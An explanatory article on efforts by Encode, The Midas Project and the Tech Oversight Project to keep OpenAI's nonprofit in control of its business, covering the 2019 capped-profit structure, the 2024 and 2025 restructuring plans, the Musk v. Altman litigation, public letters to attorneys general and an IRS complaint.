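# Campaigns by Encode, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project to preserve nonprofit control of OpenAI

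## OpenAI's nonprofit structure and the plans to change it

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. It later set up a business to raise money, which the charity controlled. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control, and three American advocacy groups, Encode, The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, were among those who tried to stop the change. OpenAI says it aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The groups wanted whoever controls such systems to answer to the public before investors. Much of the dispute concerned corporate law and the structure of OpenAI, which the company had largely designed itself.

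### Why a charity

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges. The founders thought human-level AI might arrive with little warning, and they wanted a leading laboratory that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. Rivalry with Google was also a motive. In a May 2015 email, Altman reasoned that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so "someone other than Google" should do it first, perhaps through a nonprofit that held the technology for the world. Encode staff and their co-signers reproduced that email in Not For Private Gain (2025), the first of a series of public letters about the restructuring.

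The nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., is a Delaware corporation with federal charity status. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and rule out "the private gain of any person". This purpose (the mission) is different from building AGI, as co-founder Greg Brockman said in 2019: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's Charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it (the stop-and-assist commitment).

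OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general, describes the mission inconsistently. One page says the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and another says it is to develop AGI that does. Nearly anything that keeps OpenAI ahead of its competitors would serve a mission to build AGI, but staying ahead is only a means of ensuring that AGI goes well, and sometimes the wrong one.

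### Who supervises the charity

A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for a particular beneficiary or purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, and shareholders can sue to enforce it. Directors of a charity, which has no shareholders, owe it to the charitable purpose. Because the beneficiaries are the public, state attorneys general do most of the enforcement.

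Two state attorneys general oversee OpenAI's nonprofit. Kathy Jennings of Delaware does so because it is incorporated there, and Rob Bonta of California because it operates and holds its assets there. Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers in October 2024 to ask about reports of a conversion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Bonta's office sent its own letter on 6 December. As CalMatters (2025) described it, the letter cited clauses that dedicate OpenAI's assets "irrevocably" to its charitable purpose, and asked what those assets were worth and how OpenAI planned to transfer them. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, also wrote to Bonta, reminding him that California law allows him to sue to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes.

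### The 2019 structure

Donations fell far short of the cost of OpenAI's research. OpenAI later counted $137 million in cash gifts, and by 2019 it thought it would need about $10 billion to build AGI. So that year it created a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control (OpenAI, 2019).

The nonprofit wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, a small company that managed the commercial arm, so the nonprofit's board had a manager's powers as well as a shareholder's. Contracts with investors and employees stated that the mission came before profit. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governs one of the affiliated companies, opens with a notice that the duty to the mission and the Charter takes precedence over any obligation to make a profit. The company might never make a profit, and it could put all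 its cash back into research. The agreements, as quoted by ProMarket, asked investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

Those who invested anyway accepted a cap on their returns. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first round, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits eventually reached $5 billion, the remaining $4 billion would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI made OpenAI richer than any company in history, and was too high to affect a moderately successful company. Altman said in 2020 that wealth on that scale was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

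The structure was also meant to limit conflicts of interest. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the commercial arm, and only directors without one could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. ProMarket noted that OpenAI counted a director as "independent" if they held no equity in the company, whatever other business ties they had. The nonprofit was to own any AGI, and Microsoft, the largest outside investor, had no contractual right to it.

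The board used its power in earnest once, in November 2023, when it fired Altman as chief executive after concluding that he was "not consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and within days Altman was back and OpenAI had a new board, according to TIME's history of the dispute. The board gave way because the employees could leave, which no operating agreement prevents, and not because anyone had found a flaw in its legal authority.

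### The December 2024 plan

On 27 December 2024 OpenAI (2024) proposed turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and exchange its existing interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

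A PBC is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its founding certificate. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation ultimately work for the value of the stock. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, PBC directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit. This gives directors wide discretion. For example, a board could release a profitable AI model or hold it back for another three months of safety tests. Either choice satisfies the directors' duty if they are informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

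If the board strikes the balance badly, the public cannot sue, because the statute gives the intended beneficiaries no claim on the directors. Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance, or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The form dates from 2013, but a Delaware court first ruled on PBC directors' fiduciary duties in July 2026, in a case brought by stockholders complaining mainly about money. As Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, the judge confirmed that the directors' purpose cannot simply be the best price for stockholders, but dismissed the claims under the lenient standard just described. The ruling protects a board that favours its public purpose but does not give anyone a way to force a board to do so.

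OpenAI's main reason for wanting the change was to raise capital. Its competitors were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and it wrote that investors at that scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission, and made it hard for the nonprofit to do much besides control the company. In the 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that training GPT-3 had taken more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, that Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion respectively on AI in a single year, and that rivals were offering engineers lucrative packages. They argued that if OpenAI fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

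They also told Bonta that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of the structure. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the article that first made the letter public, contrasted this claim with a Bloomberg report that the October 2024 round was oversubscribed. Both could be true, since a company can turn money away and still lose investors who dislike the terms. The investment contracts are better evidence that investors were pressing OpenAI to change its structure. According to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion that OpenAI raised in late 2024 would become debt unless the company converted. TIME reported that half of a $40 billion investment from the Japanese group SoftBank in 2025 depended on OpenAI lifting the profit caps and issuing ordinary equity.

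These terms show that investors wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. They do not show why the nonprofit also had to give up control, an objection that the April 2025 Not For Private Gain letter raised. OpenAI could in principle have simplified the shares and left the nonprofit in control, and within a month of the letter it said it would do roughly that.

### The May 2025 plan

In *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*, O'Brien and Beaty (2025) reported for the Associated Press on 5 May that OpenAI was "reversing course" and that its nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general for the decision; the Delaware Attorney General (2025) later attributed it to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta that the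 nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason, and that the PBC would need the nonprofit's consent to change the mission or sell the company.

OpenAI kept the rest of the December plan. The business would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would still hold shares in it. OpenAI now said explicitly that it would remove the caps, which it had previously kept quiet about. Altman explained that they had made sense when one project looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

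| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the business | The nonprofit, through a manager it owns | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, which the nonprofit appoints and can dismiss |
| What directors must put first | The mission | Nothing by default: they balance three interests | Nothing by default: they balance three interests |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Ordinary shares; press reports of no cap | No cap |
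| The nonprofit's financial interest | A capped stake, plus everything above the caps | Shares in the PBC | Shares in the PBC |

So the concession concerned who would choose the directors and left their duties as they were in the December plan. In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025), Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, and his co-signers argued that if the nonprofit dismissed PBC directors for putting profit before the mission, their replacements would owe the same balancing duty, face the same facts and might feel bound to make the same choice. This probably overstates how tightly the duty binds, because Delaware's standard is loose enough for directors who care about the mission to favour it heavily. The letter's point that nothing would oblige them to do so is stronger. The attorneys general also supervise the charity's board but not a PBC's, so they would largely lose oversight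 of whatever the charity could no longer manage directly.

SoftBank's investment depended on the restructuring, but after the reversal its finance chief told investors that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's point of view. The terms were not settled until October 2025, when OpenAI reached agreements with both states.

### The groups that objected

Encode is a small advocacy organisation that drafts and lobbies for AI legislation, including California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosure by AI developers. Sneha Revanur is its founder and president. Encode (2024) described itself as youth-led when it joined the dispute over OpenAI. It lists the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Heising-Simons Foundation among its funders, and it refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at top AI companies.

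The Midas Project is a watchdog nonprofit that monitors AI companies and publicises when they cut corners. Its executive director, Tyler Johnston, said on the Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* that he borrows tactics from animal-rights campaigns against corporations. The group takes no money from the companies it watches or from their leaders. It started small, with finances that Johnston put at about $50,000 when asked on the funding site Manifund.

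The Tech Oversight Project, a Washington group, campaigns against the technology industry's political influence. In a typical release, The Tech Oversight Project (2026) attacked a network backed by OpenAI money for paying social-media influencers without disclosure. The group signed the April 2025 letter against the restructuring, alongside Encode's staff, ten former OpenAI employees and the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz.

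Not all critics of the restructuring wanted to stop it. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of about 60 California nonprofits and labour groups led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to secure the charity's assets before any restructuring went ahead. "We're not opposed to the conversion of OpenAI," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told TIME. The coalition could accept a conversion that produced a fair price and an independent foundation. Encode and its co-signers would not accept any price because, in their view, no sum would give the nonprofit as much influence over AGI as it already had. Several of the former employees objected to removing OpenAI's charitable structure because it was the reason they had joined.

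Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018, founded a competitor, xAI, and sued to block the conversion. Bonta's office declined to join the suit. Tong reported for Reuters, in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, that the office thought Musk seemed to want the charity's assets for his own purposes. OpenAI repeatedly linked its other critics to Musk, and the group behind Not For Private Gain replied that it had taken no money from him or any other competitor. Encode, however, had taken its own first step within Musk's lawsuit, in December 2024.

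## Encode's legal case for nonprofit control of AGI

On 27 December 2024, Encode asked the federal court in Oakland, California, for permission to file an amicus brief in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI. An amicus brief is a legal argument that someone outside a lawsuit offers to the judge. Musk wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that keeps things as they are until a trial. Of the four requests in his motion, Encode supported only the one to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit enterprise. It did not address the other three, which concerned OpenAI's dealings with investors in rival companies, the overlap between its board and Microsoft's, and contracts in which the defendants had a personal financial interest.

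According to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), no party's lawyers wrote any of the brief, and nobody except Encode and its counsel paid for it. Musk consented to the filing, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

### The brief

A judge considering a preliminary injunction asks whether the plaintiff is likely to win, whether he would suffer irreparable harm without the order, which side would bear the greater hardship, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Encode addressed only the public interest. Musk's request also depended on showing that OpenAI had broken a promise to him, which Encode did not try to prove. The judge could therefore agree with Encode and still deny the injunction.

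Encode began by arguing that AI safety is a public interest a court may weigh. Federal precedent allows courts to consider the public interest when an injunction would affect people beyond the parties. The brief cited a public statement, signed by Altman, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that a judge who doubted this risk could still see a public interest in addressing disinformation, biased algorithms and lost jobs. It also cited a poll in which 86% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe.

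Encode then compared the duties of charity directors with those of PBC directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), Delaware's Supreme Court held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose "have a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". PBC directors need only balance the public benefit against other interests, and owe the public no such duty. OpenAI states in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is "to humanity". Encode argued that this duty would "evaporate" once a PBC ran the business.

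Two safeguards would be lost with it, one of which was the stop-and-assist commitment. Encode asked how a company required to seek a return for investors could legally stop competing with a rival and help it instead. This overstates the obstacle, since PBC directors could probably justify such a decision as serving their stated purpose. But they would also be free to refuse, so the commitment would give the public little protection.

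Encode's only evidence for the other safeguard was a text message that Altman wrote in October 2022 and OpenAI published two weeks before the brief. Altman wrote that the capped-profit structure "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A board with that power could remove investors' financial reason for pressing on with a dangerous system, whereas a nonprofit that merely held shares in a PBC could not cancel other shareholders' equity. Encode cited no contract clause, so it is unclear how a cancellation would have worked, but the message is good evidence of what Altman thought the structure was for.

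Finally, Encode argued that control over AGI is itself a charitable asset. A charity can ordinarily sell an asset for a fair price and use the money for the same purpose. Encode's brief cited OpenAI's own forecasts to argue that this sale was different. OpenAI had warned investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and Altman had said that AGI would "get built exactly once". If so, the nonprofit could not buy a comparable position later at any price, which made its control "priceless".

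The conclusion depends on the accuracy of those forecasts, which Encode took at face value. Someone who expects several companies to build AGI gradually could put a price on control of one of them. By May 2025, Altman was describing such a world when he explained why OpenAI no longer needed profit caps.

### Hinton's and Russell's statements

Encode announced the brief on 29 December with supporting statements from two computer scientists. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just won the Nobel Prize in Physics, was not a party to the brief. He said in the press release that OpenAI was founded as "an explicitly safety-focused non-profit", made safety promises in its charter, and received tax and other benefits as a non-profit. Letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient", he said, "sends a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem".

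Stuart Russell, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said the nonprofit's board was "giving up the ability to prevent OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk", and with it the board's reason for existing. He called it "abhorrent" that investors' profit-and-loss calculations alone should decide whether humans exist.

Hinton's point holds even if AGI is decades away, because it concerns what other developers learn when a charity drops its promises. Russell's argument depends on the board being able to use its power. The board's failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a reason to doubt that it can, but also a reason to strengthen the board. Both men later signed the April 2025 letter to the attorneys general.

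### The injunction ruling

Microsoft formally opposed Encode's request to file its brief, according to the list of court papers published by Law360. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief anyway, along with one from Delaware's attorney general. On 4 March 2025 she denied all four of Musk's requests. The *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) does not discuss Encode's argument.

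The ruling on the restructuring depended on whether Musk's donations, which exceeded $44 million, had created a charitable trust, a legal obligation to use the money for the agreed purpose. Musk argued that they had, but he had no signed gift agreement, only emails about OpenAI's altruistic aims. Gonzalez Rogers found the emails "highly suggestive", but OpenAI had evidence that Musk had once considered turning it into a for-profit. She called his chance of proving a trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction.

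Her other remarks were more favourable to the opponents of the restructuring. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would serve the public and the balance of hardship would favour Musk. She also agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an expedited trial in autumn 2025.

Some commentators took this as a sign that the judge thought the plan was unlawful. Stanford's Joseph Grundfest was more cautious in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), saying that there might be a trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that the judge needed more evidence. A pseudonymous blogger argued in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* that the judge's favourable remarks all start from the assumption that a trust existed.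 The order supports the blogger, since it describes the remaining factors as "derivative of, and dependent on" whether there was a trust. To assess the public interest, the judge looked to the purposes in OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, and she did not rule on whether a charity needs to control AGI.

A month later, twelve former OpenAI employees tried to file a brief of their own. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* that the brief accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. The judge refused it because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions. In a discussion titled *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied*, one commenter pointed out that Musk could have called the employees as witnesses, and that a brief is not a way around the rules of evidence. Encode had avoided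 this problem by arguing from statutes, precedents and OpenAI's published statements.

Musk also asked California for relator status, which lets a private person sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in April 2025, and OpenAI reported the refusal to the court in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). That left Musk to sue as a donor. Encode's staff next took their case to the attorneys general, who could enforce the charity's purpose directly, regardless of what Musk's emails had established.

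### Six safeguards

Encode's brief had told the court that an injunction would serve the public. The April 2025 letter from Not for Private Gain (2025) made the stronger legal claim that the nonprofit's board had no power to carry out the December 2024 plan. Under *Oberly*, an act that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning outside the corporation's powers, even if directors with no personal stake approve it.

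To show what the plan threatened, the letter listed six safeguards. Most came from Altman's own testimony to Congress in May 2023, when he described the features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn those features into obstacles. All six existed under the 2019 structure. In May 2025 Not For Private Gain (2025) assessed them again under OpenAI's revised plan:

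| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the charitable purpose a duty that the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns everything above it | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
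| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | No by default | No by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

"No by default" means ordinary Delaware law would not provide the safeguard, although OpenAI could write it into the company's documents. "Unknown" means OpenAI had made no public commitment either way.

The April letter also argued against trading control for money. OpenAI had promised that its plan would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history. The signatories compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. They added that the nonprofit might get nothing for giving up control, because it already had a valuable economic interest in the company and OpenAI proposed only to exchange that interest for shares.

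OpenAI justified the plan by saying it needed capital to keep up with its competitors. Not for Private Gain replied that this helps the mission only if the world is better off when OpenAI reaches AGI first. It doubted this because OpenAI had reportedly cut the time for safety testing, and because it had broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to the team working on AGI safety. OpenAI's legal duty to humanity set it apart from its competitors, and the plan would remove that duty. This is a good reply to OpenAI's warning about companies with no charitable mission, because the warning is weaker the more OpenAI resembles them. The letter suggested that if the concern was China, OpenAI could lend its staff and computing power to another American developer or to the government.

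The reply does not resolve the capital problem. A nonprofit in full control of a laboratory that has fallen far behind would have little influence over AGI, and a court applying *Oberly* would probably have had to weigh that threat to the mission against the threat from losing control. The signatories conceded that their preferred structure had competitive disadvantages. They argued that OpenAI had promised a higher standard, had benefited from the promise, and should not escape it under the kind of pressure the promise was designed to withstand. They did not claim that a commercial company could never build AGI responsibly.

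They asked Bonta and Jennings to stop the plan and preserve all six safeguards. Since the existing safeguards had not kept management from trying to remove them, they asked for changes to the nonprofit's board too:

- The removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.
- A majority of directors with no direct or indirect personal interest in the business.
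- Enough expertise, staff and money to oversee a company then valued at $300 billion, and regular reports on any activity that might conflict with the mission.
- Supervision of these changes by the attorneys general or an independent body.

### Why appointing directors is not enough

On 5 May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, meeting the campaign's most visible demand. The second letter described this as possibly "a step in the right direction" but identified three defects in the new plan.

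The first was the directors' duties. The capped-profit company's operating agreement required the mission to come first. PBC directors would have no such duty unless OpenAI wrote it into the new company's certificate of incorporation, its founding document.

The nonprofit would also have fewer powers as a controlling shareholder than it had as manager of the capped-profit company. A controlling shareholder ordinarily elects directors, sometimes removes them, and votes on fundamental transactions such as mergers. The letter quoted a Delaware ruling that a majority of votes "does not in itself place a shareholder in a position of active control".

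The third defect, weak enforcement, followed from this, because the attorneys general can act only through the nonprofit's board.

Suppose OpenAI has a new model that would bring in billions, and its safety staff want six more months of tests. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could order the delay as manager, and would have to decide according to its duty to the mission. Under the May plan, the PBC's directors would weigh the mission against the investors' losses and might release the model. The nonprofit could replace them with people likely to choose the delay, but the new directors would have the same duty to balance and would not be obliged to delay. The nonprofit would also be acting after the release, and dismissing directors would not recall the model.

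Not For Private Gain proposed that OpenAI write into the PBC's certificate that directors and officers owe their primary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of shareholders' interests. It also proposed making that duty enforceable in one of two ways. OpenAI could give the nonprofit at least the powers it held over the capped-profit company, including the power to dismiss executives, and protect those powers from dilution. Or it could set up another enforcement system as independent and robust as supervision by the attorneys general. Delaware law lets companies put unusual provisions like these in their certificates.

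The second letter's proposals were considerably narrower than the April demands. The signatories would now accept a PBC, and they left out the profit caps and the ownership of AGI. They wrote that those losses were not minor, but that an enforceable duty to the mission mattered more than anything else on the list.

### OpenAI's replies

OpenAI's lawyers gave its fullest public defence in a letter to Bonta on 15 May 2025. They were responding to the EyesOnOpenAI coalition's petition of 9 April, so they did not address Encode's case point by point, but several of their arguments bear on it.

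When the second Not For Private Gain letter was written, press reports had not made clear whether the nonprofit could dismiss PBC directors. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed that it could, but they did not mention a right to block the release of a model or to dismiss executives.

In its letter, OpenAI confirmed the objection about directors' duties, writing that PBC directors "must balance three interests". It presented this as an advantage, since the company would be accountable to investors while the nonprofit kept it faithful to the mission. In the same letter, it described the existing structure as having "profit always subordinated to the social mission". OpenAI did not explain how the mission would keep its priority once directors had to balance it against profit.

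The sharpest disagreement was over what the charity owned. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that its charitable assets consist "principally" of its equity in the business, which would mean it loses nothing by exchanging that equity for PBC shares of fair value. Encode argued that the nonprofit also owns its control of the business, so a fair exchange of shares could still leave it poorer. Encode has the stronger argument here, because buyers routinely pay extra for shares that carry control, so it is odd not to count control as an asset. OpenAI answered that the nonprofit would keep control, so there was nothing to value. That answer works only if appointing directors gives the nonprofit the same control as managing the company, which the second letter disputed.

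The lawyers also objected to the word "conversion" and said it was false that OpenAI planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control. When the petition was written on 9 April, however, OpenAI's published plan still had a PBC running the business without the nonprofit in charge. OpenAI had made a similar point that month in its statement to Goldman about the former employees, saying "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere". The Encode group's objection was that the nonprofit would survive without control, and nobody in the group had predicted that it would disappear.

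The lawyers offered Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, as a precedent. Its nonprofit foundation controls a company that earns revenue, which shows that a charity can lawfully run a business. The comparison does not help much with OpenAI's problem, because the Mozilla Foundation owns all of its company, so there are no outside shareholders whose returns compete with its mission.

The lawyers did not address the stop-and-assist commitment. They rejected the petition's claim that OpenAI was violating its tax-exempt status, and noted that Bonta's office had called such questions a matter for the Internal Revenue Service.

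### The trial and its outcome

*Musk v. Altman* went to trial in spring 2026, after the restructuring had taken effect. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. On 18 May a nine-person jury decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

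The finding disposed of the claims that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. Jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped with a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk himself had acted improperly, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. The deadline questions came first on the verdict form, and the jury's answers to them ended the matter. The question of whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, a toss-up in March 2025, therefore stayed unresolved.

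Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal looks difficult. The judge said that the timing of the suit was a question of fact, and that so much evidence supported the jury's answer that she had been ready "to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026).

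OpenAI won the lawsuit without any court ruling on Encode's argument. The court denied the injunction because Musk had not shown that he was likely to prove that a trust existed, and he lost at trial because he had sued too late. Neither decision settled whether control of AGI is a charitable asset, or whether a charity's directors may give it up. The attorneys general had the clearest authority to pursue those questions, but they negotiated with OpenAI instead of suing it.

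## The OpenAI Files, the tax complaint and OpenAI's subpoenas

Encode's letters to the attorneys general were mostly about which powers the nonprofit should hold over the business. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project spent the summer of 2025 arguing that the nonprofit's directors might not use those powers well. The two groups published an archive of concerns about OpenAI and its leaders in June, and The Midas Project complained to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, in July. In August, OpenAI's lawyers demanded The Midas Project's records.

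### The archive

The two groups released *The OpenAI Files* (2025) on 18 June as a website with more than 50 pages of material. Tyler Johnston had been collecting public information about OpenAI for about a year and spent the last month turning it into a report, according to Field's *The OpenAI Files will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works*. The report drew on over 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees, according to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Most were company documents and press reports, but Johnston also used confidential conversations with former staff, according to Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025).

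The groups sorted the material under four headings: the restructuring, the integrity of the chief executive, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest. On the restructuring, they wrote that OpenAI "portrays itself as preserving nonprofit control while potentially disempowering the nonprofit". The second Not For Private Gain letter, published a month earlier, made the same argument. "Potentially" was accurate in June because OpenAI had not yet settled the terms.

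The groups compared two OpenAI announcements to show how far the company had moved. In 2019 OpenAI said it was "committed—legally and personally—to our mission". In December 2024 it described a company that would balance the mission against the interests of shareholders and others. The comparison was still fair in June because the May plan kept the duty to balance these interests.

The groups also wrote that OpenAI had "admitted" to making the changes to appease investors, who had made their funding conditional on those changes. SoftBank's terms support this claim for the profit caps, but no published term required OpenAI to reduce the nonprofit's power.

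The proposed reforms fell into three areas:

- **Responsible governance:** a structure that puts the mission first, with oversight strong enough to make OpenAI manage risks carefully and keep its past commitments.
- **Ethical leadership:** an unusually high standard for the people in charge, whom someone should vet for integrity and conflicts of interest.
- **Shared benefits:** binding commitments to distribute the gains from AI widely, including the profit caps.

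The last demand went beyond what Encode and its co-signers were then asking for, since their May proposals had left out the caps.

The evidence in the archive varies in strength. OpenAI's own announcements show conclusively what it promised and when it changed its mind. The evidence about the non-disclosure agreements is nearly as strong, since a Vox reporter had read one. It barred departing employees from ever criticising OpenAI and put their vested equity at risk if they refused to sign. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, later called the affair the company's most significant crisis and said it had corrected the mistake.

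The testimony about Altman is harder to weigh. In quotations the archive takes from The Atlantic, Mira Murati, formerly chief technical officer, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, say they did not want Altman in charge of AGI. This is good evidence that two senior colleagues lost confidence in him, but they are not independent witnesses, because both were central to the failed attempt to dismiss him in 2023. The total of 200 sources has the same problem, since many press reports about one episode can rest on the same few people. A collection of concerns, even an accurate one, also does not show how often OpenAI kept its word.

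The press release was less careful than the archive. In it, Sacha Haworth, the Tech Oversight Project's executive director, said flatly that Altman had "repeatedly lied to board members" and "engaged in self-dealing". Self-dealing is a legal conclusion that would take contracts and board minutes to establish. Johnston said that the nonprofit's duty to humanity was "a legal obligation to every reader of this report". That is only loosely true, because a reader who thinks the directors have broken their duty generally has to persuade an attorney general to act.

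### The complaint to the IRS

Like the attorneys general, the IRS had power over the nonprofit, because it decides whether an organisation qualifies as a tax-exempt charity. OpenAI's own lawyers had pointed out in May that Bonta's office considered such questions a matter for the IRS.

A charity may own a profitable company. Donald Summers, a consultant to nonprofits, told Fortune (2024) that charities can be multibillion-dollar organisations with for-profit subsidiaries and debts, but cannot be "bought and sold for the benefit of private individuals". TechStory's report on the complaint quoted the IRS rule that a charity "must not be organized or operated for the benefit of private interests". This means insiders may not take the charity's earnings for themselves, and any private benefit to outsiders must be incidental to the charitable work. For example, a charity can pay its chief executive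 a market salary, but not double that because the executive has friends on the board.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy noted that OpenAI's nonprofit is legally a public charity, not a private foundation. Tax law bars private foundations from most business with their own directors, even at a fair price, but lets public charities do such business if the price is fair. So even if The Midas Project showed that OpenAI's directors sat on both sides of a deal, the IRS would still have to find that someone received more from the deal than they gave.

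Altman was the most obvious target, since he sat on the nonprofit's board and ran the business the board was supposed to supervise. According to TechStory, the complaint cited the equity he might receive in a restructured OpenAI, which could be worth billions at the company's $300 billion valuation. Altman held no shares at the time, as he had told Congress in 2023. That is a good answer to the claim that he was already profiting from OpenAI equity, but it leaves the worry that a director who might receive shares was helping to decide whether OpenAI should have ordinary shares.

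Altman's other investments raise a problem even though he owned nothing in OpenAI. According to Coinlive's summary of the complaint, he could profit from OpenAI's dealings with three partners: Helion, a nuclear fusion company; Retro Bio, which works on longevity; and Stripe, which processes payments. For example, if OpenAI agreed to buy electricity from Helion at twice the market price, Altman's stake in Helion would gain value at the charity's expense. There would probably be no violation if OpenAI paid the market price and directors with no interest in Helion approved the purchase. The case therefore depends on prices and on who took part in each decision, which outsiders can rarely see.

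The complaint also alleged that other board members had conflicts of interest. Bret Taylor, the chair, runs Sierra, which sells customer-service agents built partly on OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app sells access to many companies' chatbots, including OpenAI's. Both counted as independent under OpenAI's definition, which required only that a director hold no equity in OpenAI.

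Sierra and Quora could buy OpenAI's models whether or not the caps on investors' profits survived, so neither man had an obvious stake in the restructuring itself. The conflict would be sharper if the board had to decide whether to delay a model that Sierra's customers were waiting for. Encode wanted a strong nonprofit board to make such decisions, and this potential conflict is a better reason to worry about these directors than the tax rule.

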